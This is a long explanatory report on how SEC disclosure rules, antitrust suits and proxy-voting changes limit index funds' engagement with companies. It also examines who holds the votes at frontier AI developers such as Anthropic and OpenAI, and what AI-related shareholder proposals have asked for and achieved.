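An investor that begins trying to influence control of a company has to switch to Schedule 13D within five business days. Until ten days after it files, it may not vote its shares in that company or buy more. An active fund can put off buying, but an index fund that receives new money has to buy every company in its index, so the ban makes its holdings differ from the index. The difference would be tiny for one company but could become serious if the manager had made the same demand of several hundred. If the ban fell in the spring, when most companies hold their annual meetings, the manager could also lose the votes it was trying to use.

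The second consequence affects holdings above 10%. Owners of that size normally have to give the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months, a rule meant to stop insiders from trading on private information. Passive institutions are largely exempt. Suppose an index manager lost the exemption, bought a million shares at $100 in March because clients had deposited money, and sold a million at $110 in June because others had withdrawn it. It would owe the company $10 million, although it had not tried to profit from either trade.

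When investors form a group, their holdings are added together. If the total exceeds 10%, each member is exposed to the rule on short-term profits, as National Law Review's *SEC Staff Eases Section 13(d) Group Formation Concerns* points out. By most estimates the Big Three together hold about a fifth of the average large American company, so if they were found to have acted as a group, all three would be above the 10% threshold.

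The SEC's staff allow an investor that started on the short form and lost the right to use it to return to that form once the investor no longer seeks to influence control.

### The guidance of February 2025

Earlier staff guidance generally treated talks about executive pay, or about environmental and social matters, as compatible with the short form. On 11 February 2025 the staff replaced it with guidance under which an investor's eligibility for the short form depends on both what it wants and how it argues for it.

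The SEC says an investor cannot use the short form, whatever its tone, if it calls for changes such as the sale of the company or a large part of its assets, a restructuring, or the election of directors whom the company has not nominated. On other subjects, an investor that discusses its views and how they may inform its votes can generally keep using the short form, but one that "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures" may lose it. The SEC staff's main example is an investor that recommends a change, such as removing a poison pill or taking a particular step on environmental policy, and makes its support for the company's directors conditional on that change.

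Suppose a manager wants a company to let outside experts test a product before release. The manager can explain that it thinks outside testing protects long-term value and that, when voting, it considers how directors oversee such risks. It takes a risk if it adds that it will oppose the head of the risk committee unless the company agrees. The first conversation leaves the company more room to refuse, though a sensible executive would draw much the same conclusion from both, especially if the manager has opposed directors over such matters before.

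This part of the guidance targets the threat to oppose directors, and that threat probably explains why the campaigns for women on boards succeeded. A manager could still publish a general voting policy and apply it without discussing it with each company. This looks safer because the staff's examples concern conversations with management, but the staff do not say that it is safe.

BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily scaled back their meetings with companies in response to the guidance, Almazora reports. According to National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues New CFIs Concerning Schedule 13G Eligibility*, some institutions wrote tight agendas in advance and used disclaimers about the purpose of the meeting before they felt able to resume.

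The guidance cannot fully explain the managers' retreat. BlackRock and Vanguard had almost stopped supporting environmental and social proposals by mid-2024, before the staff changed the guidance. Political pressure and the managers' own view of the proposals had already caused much of the decline in support.

Researchers could use the guidance as a natural experiment, because it applies to a manager that owns 5.1% of a company but not to one that owns 4.9%. If private pressure from index managers had been changing companies, then after February 2025 companies in which a manager owned just over 5% should have changed less than those in which it owned just under 5%. However, a manager's central team sets one policy for thousands of companies, and may have become cautious even where the manager owned less than 5%.

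### What the staff called safe in September 2026

On 2 September 2026 the staff added three answers about ordinary conversations. The table lists them beside the earlier guidance. None is a guarantee, because the staff look at all the circumstances.

| What the investor does | The staff's position on the short form |
|---|---|
| Explains its views and how they may inform its votes | Generally keeps it |
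| Attends a meeting that the company asked for, or explains a past vote at the company's request | Attending or explaining does not by itself lose it |
| Asks the company to clarify something in its public filings | Asking does not by itself lose it |
| Tells someone campaigning for votes what it thinks and how that could affect its own vote | Talking does not by itself lose it |
| Makes its support for directors conditional on a specific change | May lose it |
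| Calls for a sale, a restructuring or rival directors | Loses it |

The answer about company requests gives companies some control over the conversation. An executive who wants to know why 30% of shareholders opposed a director can ask them and get a frank reply, but if the executive avoids a subject, the manager has to raise it with more care. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications Of Shareholder Engagement* therefore advises investors to consider who initiated the contact and whether they intend to link their votes to a requested change.

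The answer about campaigners may matter more. An index manager can still listen to an activist such as Engine No. 1, explain what would persuade it and vote for the activist's candidates, as the Big Three did at ExxonMobil. The manager's legal position would be much weaker if it helped to plan the contest.

### The report on Climate Action 100+

Five weeks later, on 7 October 2026, the SEC published a report (Release 34-106611) on the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ and the 2021 election at ExxonMobil. The report described how close the SEC thought some investors had come to planning a contest. It was the SEC's first report in eight years under Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the agency publish the results of an investigation without charging anyone.

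Legal 500 summarises the SEC's account. In 2019, SEC staff allowed Exxon to leave an emissions proposal off its ballot, and the coalition's lead investors for Exxon then campaigned against the entire board. Later that year, the coalition and several members developed an 18-month strategy to support shareholder proposals at the 2020 meeting, then have an outside activist lead a contest for board seats in 2021. One lead investor introduced Ceres, a non-profit that helps to run the coalition, to a fund manager who later joined Engine No. 1. BlackRock and State Street had hesitated to join the coalition, partly over regulatory concerns, and both came under pressure to join and to vote in line with its goals.

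The SEC brought no charges and made no finding that anyone had broken the law, but it expressed "serious concerns". Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026) quotes its main warnings:

- Investors can form a group without an explicit agreement. If an organisation "flags" important votes to its members and arranges bad publicity for those who vote the other way, this may be evidence of a group.
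- A statement that each member votes independently does not help if the evidence shows an understanding between them.
- Belonging to an organisation that wants to replace a particular company's directors could count against a manager's use of the short form, especially if the manager also commits itself to the organisation's aims and acts on them.
- Membership fees can create duties too, if the organisation spends them on a contest. Legal 500 gives the threshold: a campaign for votes has to name anyone who contributes more than $500 to it, even if the money passes through somebody else.

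The SEC accepts that institutions may exchange views with companies and with one another, and may explain their votes. But they may lose the short form when they seek to "change or influence the management and policies of an issuer". Read literally, this covers nearly all engagement, since an investor that asks for better safety reporting wants to influence a policy. Under the February guidance, investors risked losing the short form only if they also put pressure on the company. Mayer Brown calls the line between permitted and disqualifying engagement "anything but clear".

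A report of this kind is not a rule, and a court might read the law more narrowly. An index manager has little reason to test this in court, because it would bear the legal risk while most of the benefit went to its clients and its rivals' clients. The uncertainty may therefore discourage conduct that the SEC could not successfully punish.

People who followed the investigation disagree about its purpose. An SEC official told the Financial Times that the managers "came very close to not being passive", as Almazora reports. Mika Morse, who advised the SEC's previous chair on climate risk, told Inside Climate News, in an article that Mother Jones republished, that fear of investigation was holding back investors who felt a duty to raise the subject. The SEC's head of enforcement was a lawyer at Exxon during the 2021 campaign, but a spokesperson said he had recused himself and that the investigation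 began before he took the job. Since October the commission has had only two members, both Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

### Who can put a question to the vote

Index managers rarely submit proposals, so they can vote on an issue only if somebody else puts it on the ballot. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, has long required companies to print proposals from qualifying shareholders in their voting papers. A shareholder can qualify with as little as $2,000 of shares held for three years. A company that wanted to leave a proposal out usually asked the SEC's staff whether they objected.

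In November 2025 the staff stopped judging most of these requests for the coming season. A company could instead state that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, and the staff would reply, based on that statement, that they had no objection. A shareholder who disagreed could still sue, but few would think an advisory vote worth a lawsuit.

In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule, as Law360's *SEC Floats Eliminating Shareholder Proposal Rule* reports. Almazora says the plan would hand authority over proposals to the states. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) traces the plan to SEC chair Paul Atkins's aim of leaving corporate governance standards to state governments. The firm expects final versions of some of his most significant reforms in early 2027.

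A 2025 Texas law is one example of what could follow. It lets listed companies incorporated there adopt a rule that anyone submitting a proposal must have held either $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes for six months, and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal one. Large pension funds would meet it easily, but the individuals, religious orders and small charities that submit many social proposals often would not. ExxonMobil moved its legal home to Texas in 2026, so other large companies may consider doing the same.

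Even if fewer proposals reach the ballot, investors who cannot vote on a subject can still vote against the directors responsible for it. When Exxon kept the emissions proposal off its ballot in 2019, the investors behind the proposal opposed the whole board. But an index manager's vote against a director is harder to interpret than its vote on a proposal, and the February guidance makes it risky for the manager to tell the company beforehand what would change that vote.

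### Advisers and clients

Many investors pay a proxy adviser such as ISS to recommend how they should vote. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, attacked this arrangement in a speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026). He traced it to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to its clients. He argued that this sensible principle turned over the following decades into a habit of voting every share, which investors could afford only by buying recommendations in bulk. This, he said, gave a few advisers influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". He accepted that the SEC's own past decisions had contributed.

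President Trump had signed an order against proxy advisers the month before. Among other things, it directed the SEC to consider whether investors who coordinate their votes through an adviser form a group. The SEC later applied the same idea to Climate Action 100+.

The largest index managers have their own voting teams and would lose less than small institutions if advisers disappeared. Their influence might even grow. A 20% stake already carries about 25% of the votes cast, because many shareholders don't vote. If institutions with another 10% of the shares stop voting because it isn't worth the trouble, the same stake carries about 29%.

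Schemes that pass votes to fund clients reduce the manager's voting power. If a manager holds 8% of a company and clients with a quarter of that stake choose their own voting policy, the manager decides how to vote only the remaining 6%. This addresses the complaint that managers vote other people's shares without asking them. But most clients who take part choose a ready-made policy and never consider a particular company, and the manager still decides for everyone who does not choose. A company facing several policies may also find it harder to tell what would satisfy its shareholders.

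### Asking rivals for the same thing

Index managers also run an antitrust risk when they make requests of competing companies. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in rival coal producers to hold down output, and that this had raised the price of coal. The managers deny it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. Antitrust law makes an exception for shares bought solely as an investment, so here too an index manager is safer if it asks for less.

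In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made a related case about Exxon, accusing a "climate cartel" of replacing directors to cut energy production, according to Asianet Newsable's *House Judiciary Committee Report Reveals ‘Climate Cartel Of Money Managers’ Colluded*. By the Republicans' own account, the Big Three were partly victims of the campaign, because clients of BlackRock and State Street had threatened to withdraw contracts worth billions of dollars unless the two firms joined the coalition.

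The coal case is about output, so this argument is much weaker against a request that every company in an industry publish its accident record than against a request that they all produce less. If a universal owner asked rival AI developers to slow down together, that would be close to asking them to produce less, even if its only motive was safety.

### A mandate to vote and a duty to disclose

Supporters of the new limits argue that a few dozen employees at three firms control about a quarter of the votes at large companies, using money from savers who bought an index fund to follow the market. Many of those savers would disagree with one another about climate or AI, and nobody elected the staff who vote for them. The disclosure rules also have a nonpolitical purpose, because shareholders have good reason to want to know when another large shareholder is trying to change who runs the company.

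The opposing argument is that somebody has to hold boards to account. If index managers stop pressing companies, directors may answer to a hedge fund with a 1% stake, or to nobody, rather than to the savers. An index manager that is afraid to press a company cannot sell its shares instead, as an active manager can.

The case for disclosure is strong, but it doesn't justify the freeze on voting and buying that comes with the long form. A manager that wants to press for safer products could in principle file that form and state its aim publicly, which would give other shareholders the information they need. In practice the freeze makes filing so unattractive to an index fund that the duty to disclose works almost as a ban. A form that required managers to publish their requests, without the freeze, would answer the objection about secrecy and weaken accountability much less. The objection about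 mandate is harder to answer, but asking clients what they want would address it better than keeping their managers quiet.

A&O Shearman doubts that the reforms will outlast the current administration, which is about to enter its last two years. A future SEC could withdraw the staff's guidance without a formal rule change, but if Rule 14a-8 were repealed, restoring it would take much longer.

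## Who holds the votes at frontier AI developers?

The seven companies below each train advanced AI models or own a company that does. At five of them, one person or body can elect most of the board whatever other shareholders want, so a vote against directors is a weak threat.

| Company | Who can elect the board | Votes open to outside holders | Do index funds hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Slightly under half | Yes |
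| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 39% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Its shareholders, with one vote per share | Nearly all | Yes |
| Amazon | Its shareholders, with one vote per share | About nine-tenths | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | A minority | Yes, since 2026, but not through the S&P 500 |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three | About 39% of general votes | Yes, since late 2026, but not through the S&P 500 |
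| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | None for the public, because it is unlisted | No |

The figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are approximate and date from 2025. Index funds also own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI indirectly, through their shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in late 2025. The funds benefit if Anthropic and OpenAI gain value, but get no vote at either company.

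### Ordinary shares and shares with extra votes

At Microsoft and Amazon, every share has one vote. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has about a tenth of the votes, so the other shareholders could replace the whole board if enough of them agreed.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of its shares, but his carry ten votes each instead of one. This gives him about 60% of the votes, enough to elect every director alone. Alphabet also has ten-vote shares, along with a class that has no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half the votes, but neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could decide the result if the two disagreed.

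SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so it can also use the state's 2025 law to limit who may submit shareholder proposals. Musk can defeat a proposal without that law, but if the law keeps a proposal off the ballot, there is no record of how outside shareholders would have voted.

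### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people the company affects and with its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, and accounts of the final prospectus describe the same structure.

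| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company formed by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
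| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Only Anthropic's Class A shares were for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class A holders vote on shareholder proposals and on three of the seven directors.

The founders' Class F share outweighs all the Class A shares put together. If there are A Class A votes, the Class F share must carry

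A × 0.501 / 0.499 ≈ 1.004 × A

votes to make up 50.1% of the total. With 7.5 billion Class A votes, for example, it would carry about 7.53 billion. The number rises automatically when Anthropic issues new Class A shares, so selling more shares doesn't weaken the founders' control. Nor does it help outside holders when a partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, which generally turns them into Class A shares with votes.

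The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, with one vote each. Any four can therefore control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need more than a simple majority. If no majority agrees, the Class F share generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to Class A holders.

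The founders cannot elect the whole board, because the Class F share has no vote on the four directors chosen by the trust. One of those four seats needs an additional approval. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Zinner explains that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist.

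The trust doesn't run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused.

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic with the New York Times Company, which also reserves most board seats for a special class of shares. The founding family uses its shares to elect about 70% of the Times's directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. Anthropic's public shareholders also vote on a minority of seats, but they can't decide who fills them because the Class F share has more votes than they do.

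### If every Class A holder backed a proposal

Suppose a Class A holder proposes that Anthropic publish an outside safety review before each major release. If every Class A share votes for it and the Class F share votes against, the proposal gets 49.9% of the vote and fails.

That result is unlikely, because the founders own many of the Class A shares. According to Financial Express, the prospectus gives each founder about 3.2% of Class A after the offering, or 1.6% of all general votes. For seven founders this comes to roughly 22% of Class A and 11.2% of general votes. (These figures count some options and share awards, and predate a late increase in the size of the offering, which lowers them slightly.)

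| Votes on a general matter | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| The Class F share | 50.1% |
| The founders' own Class A shares | 11.2% |
| All other Class A shares | 38.7% |

If every outside holder voted for the proposal and the founders voted all their shares against it, it would get only 38.7%. The independent vote, which excludes insiders and controlling holders, would be 100% in favour. With full turnout and the founders still opposed, a reported result of 19% would mean that about half of the outside votes supported the proposal. The reported result falls further when some outside holders don't vote. If only three-quarters of the outside votes were cast, all in favour, the proposal would get about 32%.

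An index manager whose funds held 8% of Class A would have about 4% of the general votes. According to Protos, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' share of the profits is much smaller than their share of the votes. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares make up 28% of Anthropic's stock, so Class A can be at most 72%. The seven founders own 22% of Class A, which is at most about 16% of the company, or an average of 2.3% each. The Class F share does not increase their share of the profits.

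Unlike shareholders of most companies, outside shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue under Delaware law to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a large index fund would easily hold. But courts normally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, so a lawsuit is unlikely to settle how much testing is enough.

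### When the founders' and the trust's rights end

A founder can lose the right to vote on the Class F share by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders' control would therefore last about 18 months after the number of eligible members fell below three. The Straits Times reports that the founders' successors also count as eligible members, so this control could last much longer than the founders' careers. Dissolving the founders' company would also end the right.

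Class A holders would then decide shareholder proposals and elect three directors, while the trust would still elect four. Class A holders could win an advisory vote and put critics of the company on its board, but they couldn't choose a majority of the directors.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If each group contained one of the Class A directors, shareholders could replace only one a year and would need three annual meetings to replace them all. The staggered terms could matter because, in Saint-Jean's study of scandals, the effect of losing voice funds appeared only at companies without them.

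The trust's right can continue after the founders' right ends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They lose that power when the Class F share expires, because the employees' Class E shares expire with it, and the newsletter predicts that the trust will run Anthropic from then on. If the trust lost its own share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose.

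### OpenAI's non-profit owner

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's control comes from a special right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, which doesn't depend on how many shares it holds. At the time of the reorganisation it held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

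Delaware's attorney general set conditions for the reorganisation. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits. These are stronger formal powers over a particular release than those of Anthropic's trust, which can only choose directors. However, the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group had almost the same members when the reorganisation took effect, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation also grows richer as OpenAI's value rises, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

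OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. A company planning to list can first submit a draft prospectus confidentially, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot see what votes public shareholders would get. If the Foundation kept its right to appoint every director after a listing, index funds would own OpenAI shares but have no say in choosing its board.

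### How index funds became owners

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and expected trading to begin on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Index providers' rules determine when index funds become owners. Providers often make a newly listed company wait until the next scheduled index update, but several can add very large companies sooner. The dates below count the usual waiting period from the first day of trading, and a provider may add Anthropic slightly later.

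| Index | Waiting period | End of the wait for SpaceX | End of the wait for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE's global indexes | 5 trading days | Mid-June 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| MSCI's global indexes | 10 trading days | Late June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | Early July 2026 | 10 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | June 2027 | November 2027 |

The Nasdaq-100 contains the largest non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq. Since 2026, it has had a fast-entry rule for companies that would rank among the 40 largest in the index. The Russell indexes of American companies also have one.

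S&P refused to waive its rules for SpaceX. To join the S&P 500, a company must have traded for a year and made a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. Anthropic lost more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. About $72 billion of this was an accounting charge, caused mostly by a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Those two quarters should no longer count toward the profit requirement when Anthropic completes its year of trading.

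Index funds will have few votes at Anthropic at first. The public offering, including extra shares that its banks had an option to buy, came to 1.13 billion shares, or about 15% of Class A. If index funds bought 19% of those, matching their official share of the US market, they would own 2.8% of Class A and have 1.4% of the general votes. Their stake should grow as early investors become free to sell and index providers count more of the shares as tradable.

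Index providers can exclude companies that give outsiders too few votes. In 2017 S&P barred companies with several classes of shares from joining the S&P 500, but it dropped the rule in 2023. Also in 2017, FTSE Russell began requiring outside shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes. Anthropic's public offering alone carried about 7% of its general votes, so a threshold that low hardly restrains a founder. A higher threshold might have more effect, because a company would know before listing how many votes it had to offer investors. But funds that left out some of the largest companies would stop matching the market their clients expect them to track.

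### Whether founder control protects safety or removes a check

Founders with secure control can delay a product without fear that impatient shareholders will replace them. Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. The Straits Times cites as examples its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and not to develop image and video generators so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. Founder control also blocks the kind of takeover that, in Broccardo and colleagues' model, undoes a company's clean-up.

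Anthropic's founders would personally bear little of the cost of a safety measure. If a measure cost the company $1 billion, a founder with 2.3% of the shares would lose $23 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so the personal loss would be about $5 million. The pledge weakens the financial motive to skimp on safety but doesn't remove it, since a founder may also care how much the charities receive.

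Founders who control the votes can choose restraint even when it reduces profit, but control doesn't give them a reason to, and their company still faces financial and competitive pressure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and nearly all its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. A long delay to a profitable product would make those bills harder to pay, whoever held the votes. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and its business plan relies on using AI to build better AI.

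The objection to founder control is that it protects careless founders as well as careful ones. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Outside shareholders might not have prevented the harm even with control of the votes, since most of them may also have put profit first. But Mark Zuckerberg's control of the votes let him reject shareholders' warnings without risking his position.

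Anthropic's founders and trustees also have a large say in who oversees them. The trustees appoint their own successors. Because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, the company's nominating committee can include directors who are not independent. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee. Thezvi also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

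Even so, Anthropic's structure offers more protection against a founder's bad judgement than Meta's or SpaceX's. Control of the Class F share takes four founders, and trustees with no stake in the profits elect most of the directors, whereas at Meta and SpaceX one person can outvote everyone else. How much extra protection this gives depends on whether the trustees would replace directors over a safety decision that the founders supported, and whether the founders and employees would then overrule the trustees.

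## What have shareholders asked of AI companies, and what did they get?

Shareholders have mostly asked AI companies to publish reports, and boards have usually advised voting against these requests. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) covers 23 AI proposals submitted to US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Twenty went to a vote, and none won a majority. Shareholders withdrew the other three after the companies promised to disclose more.

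### What the proposals were about

The table sorts the 23 by subject, based on what Cavé and colleagues report about each investor's proposals.

| Subject | Proposals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights, mainly surveillance and targeted advertising | 8 | Mostly Amazon and Meta |
| How the company uses AI, and its ethical guidelines | 7 | Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix, Paramount, UnitedHealth, Warner Bros |
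| Misinformation | 3 | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft |
| The board's responsibility for AI | 3 | Alphabet, Amazon |
| Algorithms that select adverts and content | 1 | Alphabet |
| Effects on workers | 1 | Chipotle |

Sixteen of the 23 proposals went to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. None was specifically about the safety of advanced models, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities before release or could stop a model that escaped its control. The closest was a 2024 proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, which left the committee to decide whether to look into model safety.

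The subjects were similar over a longer period. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents a review by the proxy adviser ISS that lists 13 subjects, including child safety, weapons, data privacy and water use, but not the safety of advanced models. ISS also counted proposals that don't mention AI if the company's core business depends on it, so its total overstates how often shareholders raised AI itself. In 2025 far fewer environmental and social proposals reached the ballot, partly because the SEC had changed its guidance, but the number of AI-related proposals did not fall. Average support for AI-related proposals dropped, though less sharply than for environmental and social proposals in general.

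The choice of subjects probably reflects who submits proposals. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, submitted six of the 16 AI proposals in 2024, and most of the rest came from religious investors and socially responsible funds. These groups had campaigned on labour and human rights long before AI companies became important. By 2024 one of them, Harrington Investments, had put the same request about facial recognition to Amazon six years in a row.

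Cavé and colleagues do not name any of the Big Three as filers. The filer closest to an index investor was New York City's pension system, whose own investments track a broad US index. It submitted a proposal at Paramount.

The newest proposals concern the financial returns on AI. SOC Investment Group works with pension funds sponsored by trade unions. Its *Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They ask each company to report how much revenue its AI products bring in, and how much revenue it would need for a competitive return on what it has spent. These disclosures could improve safety or worsen it. A company that had to report poor returns might build fewer data centres, or it might release products sooner to raise revenue.

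### Reports win more votes than changes

| Company and date | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on misinformation from AI | Failed |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix, 2024 | The same | 43.3% |
| Warner Bros, 2024 | The same | Over 20% |
| Alphabet and Meta, 2024 | Reports on particular risks of AI | 10–20% |
| Amazon, 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Among the lowest |
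| Alphabet, 2024 | Give the audit committee responsibility for AI | Among the lowest |

Boards gave similar reasons for opposing these proposals. They said that they already had suitable policies, that they already published enough, or that a report would reveal their strategy to competitors. Some pointed to their spending on safety and security.

The proposals with the most support asked for general information that many companies could provide. Proposals to change the board's duties received much less support, and Cavé and colleagues explain that most investors see such requests as too prescriptive. Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, recommended voting for 17 of the 20 proposals but opposed the one for a new committee at Amazon.

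The difference is clearer in earlier votes at Amazon, where both requests concerned the same product at the same meeting. In 2019 one proposal was for the company to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the sales did not contribute to human rights violations. It got about 2% of the vote. Another was for an independent study of the risks, and it got more than a quarter. Many shareholders who wanted the risks studied were unwilling to restrict sales before they had the results.

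A proposal that a developer delay a model until outsiders have tested it would resemble the 2% request much more than the other one. A proposal to publish the results of tests the company already runs would have a better chance.

Even a request for a report can fail if the company has published something similar. Both advisers opposed the misinformation proposal at Microsoft because they thought the company had already disclosed enough. Companies therefore have a reason to publish early, and shareholders have a harder time winning support for a second request about whether the company does what its report describes.

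### How many outside shareholders agreed

Results at Meta and Alphabet are hard to compare with those at Apple, because their founders cast most of the votes. The independent vote corrects for this by removing the votes of insiders and controlling holders. If all of those holders opposed a proposal, independent support is

R / (1 − C),

where R is the reported support and C is the insiders' share of the votes cast. If they all supported it, independent support is (R − C) / (1 − C).

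In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta. If everyone voted and he opposed a proposal that got 15%, then 38% of the independent vote (0.15 / 0.39) supported it. That is about the same outside support as the reported 37.5% at Apple, where insiders own well under 1% of the shares and so have little effect on the result.

Low turnout among outside shareholders raises the insiders' share of the votes cast. If outside shareholders at Meta cast 80% of their votes, those made up 31.2% of all possible votes, and Zuckerberg's 61% made up 66% of the votes cast (61 / (61 + 31.2)). The table covers the 10–20% range, where Cavé and colleagues place the Meta proposals about specific risks.

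| Reported support at Meta | Independent support if all outside votes were cast | Independent support if 80% were cast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 15% | 38% | 44% |
| 20% | 51% | 59% |

Most outside shareholders therefore supported a proposal near the top of that range, while fewer than a third supported one near the bottom. Companies publish only vote totals, so the calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted as his board advised. It also does not adjust for the votes of other executives and directors. If they opposed the proposals too, support among independent shareholders was slightly higher.

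The independent vote shows whether a proposal failed because the founder opposed it or because other shareholders did too. At Amazon, where Jeff Bezos has only about a tenth of the votes, proposals on the risks of AI got between 10% and 20% of the vote. Removing his votes raises a 20% result only to about 22%, so most outside shareholders did not support those proposals.

### Meta and Alphabet in 2026

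All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's May 2026 meeting failed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Zuckerberg could have defeated them all on his own, so the failures don't show what other shareholders wanted.

Alphabet investors asked for a report on how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes the campaign on the eve of the 5 June vote. The proposal asked Alphabet to assess whether gaps in its oversight could let governments that overreach use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, and to recommend ways to reduce the risk. One of its examples was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

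Zevin Asset Management led a coalition of more than 40 investors supporting the proposal. When Alphabet's board opposed it, the coalition wrote to ask for a meeting. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that the investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether Google would step in if it found misuse. Their concern had grown in 2025, when Alphabet replaced its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a more general commitment to act responsibly.

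Some members of the coalition also made a financial argument. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim investment firm, said Alphabet could struggle to recruit talented people because many students had pledged not to work there while it held such contracts.

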